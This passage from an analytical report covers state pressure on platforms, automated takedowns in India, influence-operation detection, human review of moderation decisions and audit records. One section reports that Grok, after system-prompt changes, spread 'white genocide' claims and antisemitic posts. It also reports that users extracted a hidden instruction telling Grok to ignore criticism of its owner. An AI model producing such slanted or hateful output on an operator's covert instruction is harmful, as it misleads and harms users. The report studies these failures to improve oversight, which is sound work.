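The size of the increase does not prove political censorship. Meta says it restricted content involving online gaming and gender-based harassment as well as threats to India's sovereignty, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s India content restrictions jump 131-fold to 5.44 million*. Indonesia, which also requires Meta to block content automatically, had 20.6 million restrictions in the same period, and Meta says more than 20 million of them concerned gambling. ABP Live's *In-Depth Analysis* adds that the protest-related restrictions reported in July and October 2026 came too late to explain the January-to-June figure.

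But the total does not rule out censorship either, since Meta's counts do not show who requested each restriction or why. Meta's *India* gives somewhat more detail for the previous half-year. It attributes more than 22,000 restrictions to court orders about AI-generated content on local politicians, and more than 9,000 to directions from two ministries and a cybercrime agency.

The evidence of misuse comes from individual cases. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes the case of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical movement with 24.8 million Instagram followers that led nationwide protests. After a protest on 20 July, its account became temporarily unavailable in India, and the notice cited only a "legal request".

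On 10 October, while police were detaining people at another of the movement's protests, the IT ministry sent Meta an advisory asking it to check that its recommendation algorithms did not cause "disproportionate exposure of users to a single or limited set of narratives". A government worried about an influence operation could have made the same request. The next day, Instagram restricted access in India to a video of a woman clinging to a pole as officers tried to detain her. The video had been viewed more than 11 million times. By mid-October, the Software Freedom Law Center, an Indian digital rights group, had documented more than 200 removals connected with the protests.

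Two lawsuits suggest that the automated system removes much more than exact copies. LiveLaw, a legal news publisher, is suing over three Instagram videos that reported on Supreme Court proceedings. NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* reports that two of them disappeared within 15 minutes of upload. The youth wing of Congress, the main opposition party, is suing over posts that include a wedding invitation and a birthday greeting between party workers. Its petition says the posts share only the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi.

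No court has yet tested these claims, and Meta says it is neutral and follows Indian law. If the petitioners are right, the cause could be a matching tool set too loosely, a very broad order, or a deliberate attempt to hide the opposition leader before state elections. The user would see the same notice in each case.

India is one of seven markets where Meta does not tell users which authority asked for a restriction, according to The Straits Times' *Meta battles political storm in India as Congress party sues, stages protests*. Users, journalists and rights groups have had to infer the pattern from individual notices. A notice that named the authority and identified the original item would let users show at once that their post was not a copy. Someone independent of the government would also have to see the orders to find out whether the original one was lawful.

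The February rule requires "appropriate human oversight" and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias, but a reviewer who confirms that a post is an exact copy has no reason to ask whether the first order was an abuse. The first order may itself take effect without human review. Iyer cites a Reporters Without Borders report that Meta connected its systems directly to Sahyog, so that requests take effect without any employee looking at them. ABP Live found no confirmation of this from Meta.

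The courts are also slow compared with a three-hour deadline. The court set the next hearing in both cases for 18 January 2027, with the state elections due early that year. Meta's lawyer argued in December 2026 that the Congress petitioner should have gone to the platform's grievance officer first, according to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*. But if a government order caused a restriction, complaining to the platform leaves the order in place.

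Challenges to Sahyog itself have stalled. The Karnataka High Court upheld the portal in September 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court paused the remaining proceedings in two high courts while it considered a government request to hear them together, according to Asianet Newsable's *SC stays HC proceedings on pleas challenging Sahyog Portal, IT Rules*.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can also pressure a platform privately, which leaves no rule for a court to strike down. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two US states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Much of the correspondence became public only because the plaintiffs sued and obtained officials' emails. Lower courts found that some officials had probably coerced platforms or done something close to it, and restricted their contact with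 platforms.

The Supreme Court reversed this in June 2024, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that they had not shown that officials were likely to cause future restrictions on their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate such content and had started doing so before many of their contacts with officials.

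The court did not decide whether any official had violated the First Amendment. Justice Alito, in dissent, thought that at least one plaintiff had shown enough to proceed and that the evidence of coercion was strong. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The rule against coercion is therefore fairly clear, but it is hard to prove that pressure caused a particular decision.

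Automation makes that proof harder. If an official persuades a platform to widen a classifier's definition of misinformation, thousands of users may lose reach even though the official never named any of them. Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion warned that governments could steer moderation by supplying standards that platforms encode in their systems. They also thought platforms might offer or withhold moderation features to win concessions from regulators. A dated log of official contacts, kept alongside the log of changes to rules and thresholds, would have shown much of what the *Murthy* plaintiffs had to learn through court proceedings.

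### The American charge against the DSA

Republican politicians in the United States accuse the European Union of applying similar pressure through legislation. In a July 2025 report, the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee called the Digital Services Act a "foreign censorship threat". They argued that the risk of large fines pushes platforms to remove lawful speech. Since platforms prefer to apply one set of rules worldwide, Americans would lose that speech too.

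The European Commission replies that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful content. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in March 2025 that EU and national regulators have no power to moderate content or to impose a particular approach to moderation. The first fine under the law, €120 million against X in December 2025, supports her claim to some extent, because it was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for failing to delete posts.

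A law can encourage removals that it does not require. A platform that faces penalties for leaving up illegal posts, but none for removing legal ones, has a reason to remove doubtful cases. The evidence that this happens on a large scale is weak. A 2024 study by the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, examined deleted comments on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden, and found that between 87.5% and 99.7% were lawful, depending on the country and platform. But platforms and page owners ban much lawful material under their own rules, so a high figure does not show that the DSA caused the deletions. A more convincing test would compare removals before and after the law took effect, with similar countries outside the EU as a control.

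The critics have a stronger case about what officials say. In July 2023 Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, suggested that the EU could shut down platforms that failed to remove content inciting unrest. After 65 civil society organisations asked him to clarify, he said the EU opposed arbitrary blocking. Because he had made the threat in public, his critics could challenge it within weeks without going to court.

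### When the owner changes the instructions

The owner of a defence can change it without having to persuade anybody. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on X, and many ask it whether posts are true. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user's question. According to the company, the change bypassed its review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person responsible.

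Users noticed the change within hours because it was crude. A subtler instruction, for example to treat one party's claims a little more sceptically, could have lasted much longer. In February 2025, users had got Grok to reveal a similar instruction, which told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had acted without approval.

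After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. It did publish prompts, which in early July included a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update to code outside the underlying language model. It said the update had been active for 16 hours.

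Publishing the prompt helped outsiders connect the behaviour to a change in the instructions, but it did not prevent the harm, and monitoring did not stop it quickly. The public also cannot confirm that a published prompt is the one running, or see changes elsewhere in the software. An outside auditor with access to the live system and its change history could check both. The promised review of prompt changes guards against a rogue employee but offers little protection if the reviewers' own boss wants the change.

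### A list nobody could check

Operators can also mislead the public by accident and then be slow to correct the false impression. In August 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed the hashtags and links that were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts supposedly linked to Russian influence. Journalists often cited it as evidence that Russian bots were promoting an American political cause.

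The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret, arguing that their owners would otherwise change their behaviour. Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on it from the dashboard's requests for data, and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people with no evident connection to Russia. Some employees wanted to say so publicly, but the company never did. The public learned of this in January 2023, when the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal emails that Musk had made available after buying Twitter.

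The Alliance replied that it had never claimed every account was a bot or under Russian control. Its list had included accounts that amplified Russian themes, knowingly or not, and it said it had tried to correct journalists who misread the dashboard. This reply is partly fair, since the published methodology did contain such caveats. However, readers could not tell how many accounts fell into each category, and the meaning of the dashboard's graphs depended on those numbers. Taibbi's reporting is also limited, because he selected from the emails of a company that had reasons to dislike outside criticism.

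The Alliance could have kept the list private and still let independent researchers examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. That would probably have exposed the problem in 2017. A successor dashboard, launched in 2019, tracked accounts openly linked to governments, which anybody could check.

### False reports from outside

Many platforms let users report posts that break the rules, and use the reports to help decide what their systems examine or restrict. A group that wants to silence someone can therefore file many false reports. In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that did this to activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. The targets could see that they had lost a post or an account, but not that the complaints came from a single group. Meta could, because it held the records of who had reported what.

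Newer defences may share this weakness. Schroeder and colleagues describe "AI shields", optional filters that label or hide posts from likely swarms. They propose pooling users' anonymised feedback from these shields into a public early-warning system, but acknowledge that swarms could manipulate it by approving their own propaganda and blacklisting legitimate opponents. The obvious precaution is to treat a burst of reports as a reason to review a post, never as evidence against it. Platforms can also check for coordination among the people who report posts, and give less weight to those whose past reports proved false.

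### France's attempt at a limited agency

France has tried to build a state defence that is hard to misuse. The government created VIGINUM in July 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. The agency sits within the secretariat for defence and national security, under the prime minister, and cannot order a platform to remove anything. Its remit covers operations that involve a foreign actor, spread inaccurate or misleading claims by artificial or automated means, and threaten the nation's fundamental interests. A domestic protest movement that posts misleading claims should therefore fall outside it.

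A December 2021 decree limited VIGINUM's automated data collection. The agency could gather only publicly accessible content on platforms, could not use facial recognition or voice identification, and had to delete the data by fixed deadlines. These rules meaningfully restrict surveillance, but analysts often have to collect posts before they know whether a foreign actor is involved, so they will inevitably collect some French citizens' political speech.

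An ethics and scientific committee, chaired by a member of France's highest administrative court, monitors VIGINUM's work. It can make recommendations but cannot veto an operation, and it sends an annual report to the prime minister, whose office VIGINUM also ultimately serves. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the committee restrains the agency in practice, because advice that leads VIGINUM to drop an investigation leaves no public trace. If a government set out to abuse the agency, the legal limits would probably restrain it more than the committee would, although a government can also amend its own decrees.

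VIGINUM's evidence is easier to check than Hamilton 68's. In February 2024 it published a technical report on a network of 193 pro-Russian websites, which it called Portal Kombat and others call Pravda. This let other researchers examine the same sites, and several have since done so. Schroeder and colleagues cite the network as an apparent attempt to plant propaganda in the training data of language models. But outsiders can check only the cases the agency chooses to publish, so publication would not expose a government that ignored foreign operations helping its own side.

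### Mandates as weapons

Schroeder and colleagues want the law to require swarm detection, but they warn that politicians could weaponise a poorly designed mandate, for instance through biased judgment calls. A mandate could also entrench today's large platforms by making decentralised alternatives impractical.

They also see neglect as a danger. Domestic politicians are among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict tools that help their own campaigns. Companies may do too little for fear of a partisan backlash. The same government could make both errors, energetically pursuing its opponents' networks while leaving its supporters' networks alone.

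The commercial penalties they favour, such as removal from app stores, can also be abused. A week before the October protest in Delhi, BitChat, a messaging app that works without an internet connection, disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores in India. Iyer treats the removal as part of the government's crackdown. If a ministry decides which platforms have failed to comply, commercial penalties give it another way to punish them. An independent regulator or a court would have to decide whether a platform has complied, on evidence the platform can see and contest.

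## Where should human review sit, and does it catch the machine's errors?

The usual remedy for a detector that suspends innocent people is to have a person check its decisions, but this takes many reviewers. In the earlier example, a platform with 10 million accounts flags 189,000 of them, 90,000 correctly and 99,000 wrongly. At three minutes a flag, checking them all takes 9,450 hours. That is a full 40-hour week for 236 people, and the election would be over before they finished.

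Real moderators often work much faster. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, timed 25 Snapchat moderators, who took 18 seconds on average to judge a post. At that speed the whole queue would take about 950 hours. But a moderator can judge most posts by reading them, while a flag for coordination concerns an account's relations with other accounts. The reviewer has to look through several accounts' histories, so three minutes may be too few.

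Suppose the reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong flags and 10% of the correct ones. They leave 19,800 innocent accounts suspended and release 9,000 of the operation's accounts. Precision rises from 48% to 80%.

If reviewers rubber-stamp half the flags, approving them without really looking, and apply the same skill to the rest, the number of innocent accounts suspended triples to 59,400 and precision reaches only 59%. They also release just 4,500 of the operation's accounts, so a manager who counts only how many the platform removes would see rubber-stamping as an improvement. Counting only the innocent accounts released would also mislead, because a reviewer who released 80% of all flags at random would free as many innocent accounts as the careful team, along with 72,000 of the operation's.

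Even careful review can't make up for a detector's errors when its target is very rare. If the operation were a tenth of the size, the same team would suspend 8,100 of the operation's accounts and 19,980 innocent ones, a precision of 29%. The platform would have to raise the detector's threshold before reviewers could make the results acceptable.

### Five places to put a reviewer

The table compares five arrangements for handling the same 189,000 flags. In all five, a review takes three minutes and reviewers are equally skilled. The table assumes that 100,000 of the flags are high-confidence, that 80,000 of those are correct, and that one in ten wrongly suspended users appeals.

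| What the reviewer does | Reviewer hours | Delay | Innocent accounts still suspended | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every suspension | 9,450 | A week for 236 reviewers | 19,800 | Those where the reviewer makes the same mistake as the detector |
| Approves uncertain cases only | 4,450 | None for confident flags, half a week for the rest | 35,800 | Confident errors |
| Watches and can halt the system | 168 a week for one seat staffed day and night | None | 99,000, unless the watcher steps in early | Individual mistakes that leave the totals looking normal |
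| Hears appeals | 495, plus time spent on the operation's own appeals | The user waits while suspended | 91,080 | Mistakes that nobody appeals |
| Checks 1,000 random flags | 50 | None, but corrections come later | About 98,600 | Nearly every individual mistake |

All five also miss the operation's accounts that the detector never flagged, of which there are 10,000. To find them, someone would have to search the unflagged accounts, and only about one in a thousand of these belongs to the operation.

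Only approval in advance can stop a wrongful suspension before it happens, but it lets an operation keep running while its accounts wait in the queue. A platform could demote flagged accounts in the meantime, but then part of the punishment comes before the review. Software can shorten the queue somewhat. *Experiences with the Introduction of AI-based Tools for Moderation Automation*, a 2021 account of a live moderation team for voice forums, reports that the tools saved 40% of the team's time but only 17% of its costs.

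A person who monitors an automated system is cheap to employ but has a very difficult job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on decades of research about people who supervise machines. Bainbridge described the basic problem in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less they know about the situation when they have to step in. People who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's next step also stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

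Mitchell and colleagues write about AI agents and have no data on moderation, but someone watching a dashboard of suspensions is in much the same position. An automatic alarm for a sudden rise in suspensions, or for a rise among one party's supporters, would probably be more reliable than a person watching for it. Even with an alarm, the watcher would act only after the first wave of suspensions.

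EU law does not let platforms decide appeals by machine alone. Appeals use reviewers' time well because users pick out the doubtful cases and supply the missing context. But appeals help only people who know that the platform acted against them, and many users don't know that it has demoted their posts. People running influence operations can also file appeals in bulk with little effort.

Reviewing a random sample of flags helps few people directly, but it is the least time-consuming way to learn how often the detector is wrong. If reviewers judged every case correctly, a sample of 1,000 would put precision at 48%, give or take three percentage points. Reviewers with the skill assumed here would put it at 53%. For the smaller operation, they would put it at 26% when the true figure is 8%, because most of the flags are bad and they would wrongly approve a fifth of those. The sample therefore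 needs more careful review than the daily queue gets. Two people working separately, spending half an hour per flag between them, would need 500 hours in total, about a twentieth of the time needed to check every flag quickly.

### Why routing by confidence leaves errors unseen

Platforms commonly send only uncertain cases to human reviewers. According to Calabrese and colleagues, platforms immediately remove content that their systems flag with high confidence, while trained reviewers handle other suspected violations, users' reports and appeals.

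In the table, 20,000 of the detector's confident flags are wrong, and no reviewer sees them. More time or better training would reduce the 15,800 mistakes that reviewers leave among the uncertain cases, but even perfect reviewers could not bring the total below 20,000.

A detector's confidence reflects only the evidence it has. The volunteers from one party branch look very suspicious, and the data doesn't include the fact that would clear them. More of the same data would only make the detector more confident. In the tests by Iannucci and colleagues, many ordinary accounts looked more synchronised than the real operation. If a platform had automatically suspended the highest scorers and sent the rest for human review, it would have suspended many innocent accounts without review while the operation's accounts went to a reviewer.

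These errors can also persist from one version of a detector to the next. If a platform trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, as Meta does, but reviewers never see the flags the detector is confident about, the training data contain no corrections to those flags.

Routing can still improve average accuracy. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested it on a task close to fact-checking, in which people and an AI rated whether AI-generated sentences were true. Choosing between the human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. People may see few cases under such a design. In one experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people helped with 191 questions on which the AI's confidence was low, and the AI's answers stood for the rest of the 952-question test. This is a sensible way to raise a test score,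 but higher average accuracy doesn't help a user the platform has wrongly suspended.

A platform that routes by confidence should therefore also review a random sample of its confident decisions. At three minutes each, reviewing 500 would take 25 hours and would show that about one in five was wrong. Platforms could also let people decide where to trust the model. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), moderators write rules for when to rely on it, for example only on posts that contain a certain word. A reviewer who knew about party branches could exclude them in advance, though a manager could use the same power to exempt an ally.

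### What happens when people check a machine's work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) in its discussion of automation bias. In that experiment, 2,784 crowdworkers checked greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves to control the errors. Each participant checked ten tables, and the results come from the last seven, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

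Participants caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a rule about which figures count. On one table the suggestion was correct, but recognising this required knowledge of an accounting distinction, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Telling a party branch from an influence operation is much more like applying a rule than spotting a wrong digit.

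Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

That inclination matters in moderation because the two kinds of mistake hurt different people. If a reviewer can confirm a suspension with one click but must write a paragraph to reverse it, more innocent users are likely to stay suspended. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct those the first group rejects.

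Two remedies had no clear effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the task was hard or the bonus small. Showing three wrong AI suggestions at the start did not make people more careful later. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. However, fewer than half the participants had answered the attitude survey, and scepticism may go with other traits that affect accuracy.

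The experiment resembles moderation only loosely. Participants checked ten tables, each with a known right answer, and nobody's account was at stake. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether the supposed AI made people worse at the task.

Calabrese and colleagues studied conditions much closer to real moderation work. Their 25 professional moderators each judged 2,400 English posts, most of them hateful. They saw 800 posts without any explanation, 800 with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the offending words highlighted and labelled. In each set, a tenth of the posts broke no rule. In the two sets with explanations, another tenth broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation.

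Neither the highlighted explanation nor the rule text significantly changed moderators' accuracy, even on harmless posts or when the explanation was wrong. The highlighted explanation made moderators 7.4% faster. The rule text made no difference to speed, perhaps because most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. It is encouraging that bad explanations did not measurably lead these professionals into error, but good explanations did not help them catch mistakes either. Without explanations, accuracy ranged from 73% to 92% across moderators, so which moderator reviews a post may matter more than what the moderator is shown. This range is uncertain because the researchers scored the moderators against crowdworkers' labels, which may have been wrong.

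The gap between the two studies fits a wider pattern. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine that found it tested workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the answers and earned more by hurrying. Experiments with crowdworkers therefore probably exaggerate how often a committed professional would accept a machine's answer without checking it, but they may be a fair guide to how a moderator behaves when the employer rewards speed.

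People can also be too reluctant to accept a machine's verdict. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports, as its title indicates, that people wrongly dismissed an AI's judgment when it confidently accused someone. Flagging an account for coordination is also an accusation, so reviewers may clear accounts that the detector flagged correctly. An experiment that counts only the machine errors that reviewers fail to catch would miss these mistakes.

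There is only rough evidence from live platforms that human review helps. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had fewer human moderators and relied more on automation. The European Commission's impact assessment for the DSA linked this change to a rise in wrongful removals and appeals. This suggests the missing reviewers had been catching errors, but the pandemic also changed what people posted.

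### Explanations, and judging before the machine

The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers catch more errors when they see an explanation of the machine's decision. An explanation can be persuasive even when the decision is wrong. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies which found that explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice without making them more accurate, or had no significant effect on trust.

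Daish and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation, which warned people how ethnically biased an AI recommendation might be. They asked 48 people without relevant expertise to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates, sometimes alone and sometimes with AI advice. Those who saw the warnings showed less ethnic and sex bias than when they decided alone, and were marginally fairer than with the same balanced advice but no warnings. The warnings came from a random number generator, so they probably helped by reminding people about bias, not by informing them about a particular recommendation. The study is small and did not involve moderation, but a similar reminder would be easy to test on reviewers who handle posts in a dialect that the detector often misclassifies.

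How an AI presents its suggestions may matter more than whether it gives reasons. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed under German law. One group saw a single legal category suggested by an AI, with a reason. Another saw arguments for and against several categories, and a third had no help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right category more often than those who saw a single suggestion. People were faster with a single suggestion when it was right, but it did not improve the reasons they wrote for their reports and could make those reasons worse. The participants were ordinary users reporting posts, not trained reviewers deciding cases, but both have to choose which rule applies when they are uncertain.

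The experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* support the same conclusion. People relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence, but not when they saw only search results and extracts of evidence. Showing only this evidence also gave the best results when the researchers combined human and AI ratings. For a coordination detector, this would mean showing the reviewer the matching posts and their times but not the suspicion score.

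A stricter version requires reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own. The evidence for this approach in moderation is mainly indirect, since neither Beck and colleagues nor Calabrese and colleagues compared the two orders.

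People may not choose to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a study of people checking articles that used statistics, 13 of 22 participants let the AI go first and then decided for themselves. Some participants who worked with data professionally deliberately limited their use of the AI. A platform that wants independent judgments from everyone will have to build them into the process.

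### Can a human in the loop make things worse?

The strongest critics of human review say requiring it can do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on oversight of decisions that algorithms make or inform. He argues that these policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most of the research suggests they can't do reliably.

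If that is right, the requirement does more damage than an ordinary ineffective rule. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer every objection by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise legitimises a system that the agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If the system then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision. In the election example, a manager who lowers the threshold two days before the vote can say that a trained reviewer approved every suspension, even though the reviewer had three minutes and no say over the threshold.

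Green doesn't want governments to drop human oversight and let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the task, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that document through a democratic process before the agency could use the algorithm. Without evidence that people could oversee it effectively, the agency could not use it in decisions.

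Two things limit how far this argument applies to platforms. Green was writing mainly about courts, welfare offices and similar bodies, and the newer result from Snapchat suggests that experienced moderators do not always repeat a machine's errors. A platform also adjusts its detectors far more often than a court changes its software, so public approval of every change would be unworkable, but approval could instead cover the method for setting thresholds and the evidence for the review process. If a government wants to misuse a defence, approval by bodies it controls would add little protection.

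His point about blame holds even if reviewers are fairly good at their jobs. In the example, a team that overturns 80% of wrong flags still leaves 19,800 innocent people suspended, mostly because of the detector and the threshold, which the reviewers did not choose.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound more environmentally friendly than they are. In engineering, a control loop carries information to an operator and the operator's instructions back to the machine, but in everyday speech, keeping people "in the loop" just means informing them. Companies can therefore use the phrase to suggest control when the person only receives information. The law can encourage this. Some European data protection rights apply only to decisions based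 *solely* on automated processing, so companies have a reason to put a person somewhere in the process.

Wilson and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the people, but improved it where the people were better than the AI.

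The comparison is between the human-AI combination and whichever of the two did better alone, so the combination can improve as the AI improves and still fall further behind it. Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to worse outcomes therefore doesn't follow. If an AI is right 95% of the time and a person's interventions lower that to 92%, the result is worse than the AI alone but still better than an older combination that was right 85% of the time. Average accuracy may also be the wrong target for suspensions, where a platform might accept losing some correct flags to protect innocent users.

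*Humanwashing*, a short conceptual paper with no experiment, suggests that when a system is said to have a human in the loop, people should ask how that person affects decisions and what evidence shows it. A platform could answer with its reversal rate and an independent estimate of how many flags should have been reversed. In the example, 52% of flags are wrong, so if reviewers reverse only 2% of all flags, they are rubber-stamping almost everything.

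### What makes review worth having

The finding that combinations gain where people outperform the AI suggests that review is likely to help when the reviewer has something the detector lacks, such as knowledge of a dialect, local politics, or the user's side of the story. A reviewer who sees only the detector's score and the posts behind it will struggle to improve on the detector. Giving a coordination case to someone who knows the region is therefore likely to help more than adding another general reviewer.

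Reviewers should judge the account before they see the score or the proposed penalty. But if the queue contains only flagged accounts, they already know that the detector flagged each one. The platform can prevent this by mixing in accounts that the detector didn't flag. Adding one for every four flagged accounts would raise the workload from 9,450 hours to about 11,800, and reviewers would occasionally find an account that the detector had missed.

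Time limits and working conditions affect accuracy as well as welfare. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people anchored more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Other researchers found that people who had worked with AI were more bored and less motivated when they returned to working alone. Moderators also spend their days looking at violent and degrading material, which is distressing and wears out experienced staff. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks, training them to notice their own fatigue, and having them regularly work without the AI to maintain their skills. These remedies come from research on other jobs, and their effect on moderators' error rates is uncertain. A quota that allows 18 seconds a case would probably undo most of their benefit.

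Reviewers' authority matters most when the problem is misuse. A reviewer who can reverse a suspension but not question the threshold can only correct errors one at a time while the manager produces new ones. Reviewers need to be able to halt a batch that looks wrong and report a suspicious rule change to someone their manager does not control. They also need protection from penalties for reversing too many decisions, because a target for agreement with the machine pressures them to approve its decisions without checking.

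A platform can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting accounts whose true status it already knows in the queue, without telling reviewers which they are. At three minutes a case, a reviewer handles 800 cases in a 40-hour week. If one in 50 is a planted innocent account, that makes 16 tests a week. The careful reviewer in the example would wrongly approve suspending about three of these accounts, and the one who rubber-stamps half the flags would approve suspending nine or ten. The platform should also plant some of the operation's accounts, because otherwise reviewers could pass by clearing everyone. Beck and colleagues propose spreading deliberately manipulated cases through a task in this way, but they did not test it.

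These tests are reliable only if their reference answers are correct. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) warns that if the reference answers share an AI's errors, people who rightly doubt the AI are marked wrong. A platform that took its planted cases from the detector's past decisions would make the same mistake. The answers should come from people, ideally outside the company, who investigated each account without seeing whether the detector had flagged it. Outsiders could also plant matched accounts that behave identically but support rival parties. If reviewers or the detector treated these accounts differently, that would expose a political slant, accidental or deliberate.

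Platforms also need to recheck decisions where the reviewer agreed with the machine. In the rubber-stamping example, reviewers are wrong about roughly 10% of the 44,100 accounts they release, which are reversals of the machine's decision, and 41% of the 144,900 suspensions they confirm. A manager who rechecked only the reversals would see the lower error rate and conclude that the team was doing well.

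A second reviewer who works without seeing the first one's answer can reveal hard cases as well as careless work. In 2023 Meta's systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two reviewers reached opposite conclusions, so the case went to specialists. They decided the video broke no rule, and the Oversight Board later agreed. If Meta had used only one reviewer, the result would have depended on which of the two it asked.

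## What must be recorded so that a decision can be checked later?

Anyone who reopens a suspension has to rely on the records the platform kept, which are often inadequate. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note that after an error, organisations often can't establish which version of a system was running or who approved it, because the details are spread across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads, or nobody wrote them down.

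Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that records should let people review both a single decision and the process behind it. For a detector, that means keeping a history of its settings as well as a record of each case.

### The record of one suspension

Suppose the platform in the election example suspends the account of a local party branch volunteer on the Thursday before a Sunday vote. This invented example shows a record that would let someone check the decision months later.

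| Field | Entry | Question it lets an auditor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector; no user report or official request | Did somebody outside the platform set this off? |
| Evidence | 31 links shared with 39 other accounts, with the time of each post, as collected at 14:00 on Thursday | Did the posts support the decision, even if users have since deleted them? |
| Software | Detector version 4.2; the exact version, prompt and settings of the LLM that summarised the case | Does the same software give the same result again? |
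| Score and threshold | Score 0.93, threshold 0.90; a named manager lowered it from 0.95 on Wednesday | Would the platform have suspended this account on Tuesday? |
| Rule | The ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the facts that made the account inauthentic | Does the evidence fit the rule, or does it show only coordination? |
| Action and reach | Suspended worldwide at 15:10 on Thursday; 2,300 followers, about 4,000 views a day | How much speech did this stop, and did similar accounts get a milder penalty? |
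| Review | One reviewer approved after 40 seconds, having seen the score | Did anybody really examine the case? |
| Notice | The full text sent to the user | Did the user learn the real reason? |
| Appeal | Filed on Thursday at 18:00; account restored on Monday at 11:00 | Did the remedy come in time? |

Each step looks proper on its own. The score was above the threshold, but the platform would have left the account alone on Tuesday. A person approved the decision, but nobody could look through 39 other accounts in 40 seconds. The appeal succeeded, but the volunteer was silent until after the vote. Ojewale and colleagues want logs to include approvals and exemptions from the rules, with the reasons for them, as well as the technical data.

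*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) judges a record by whether a reader can use it to explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. By that test, the table lacks a statement of what the suspension does not establish. A finding of coordination doesn't show that the volunteer is a bot or works for a foreign government, but people may read it that way, as journalists did with Hamilton 68. The record should also state what would end the suspension, such as proof that the accounts belong to a real party branch.

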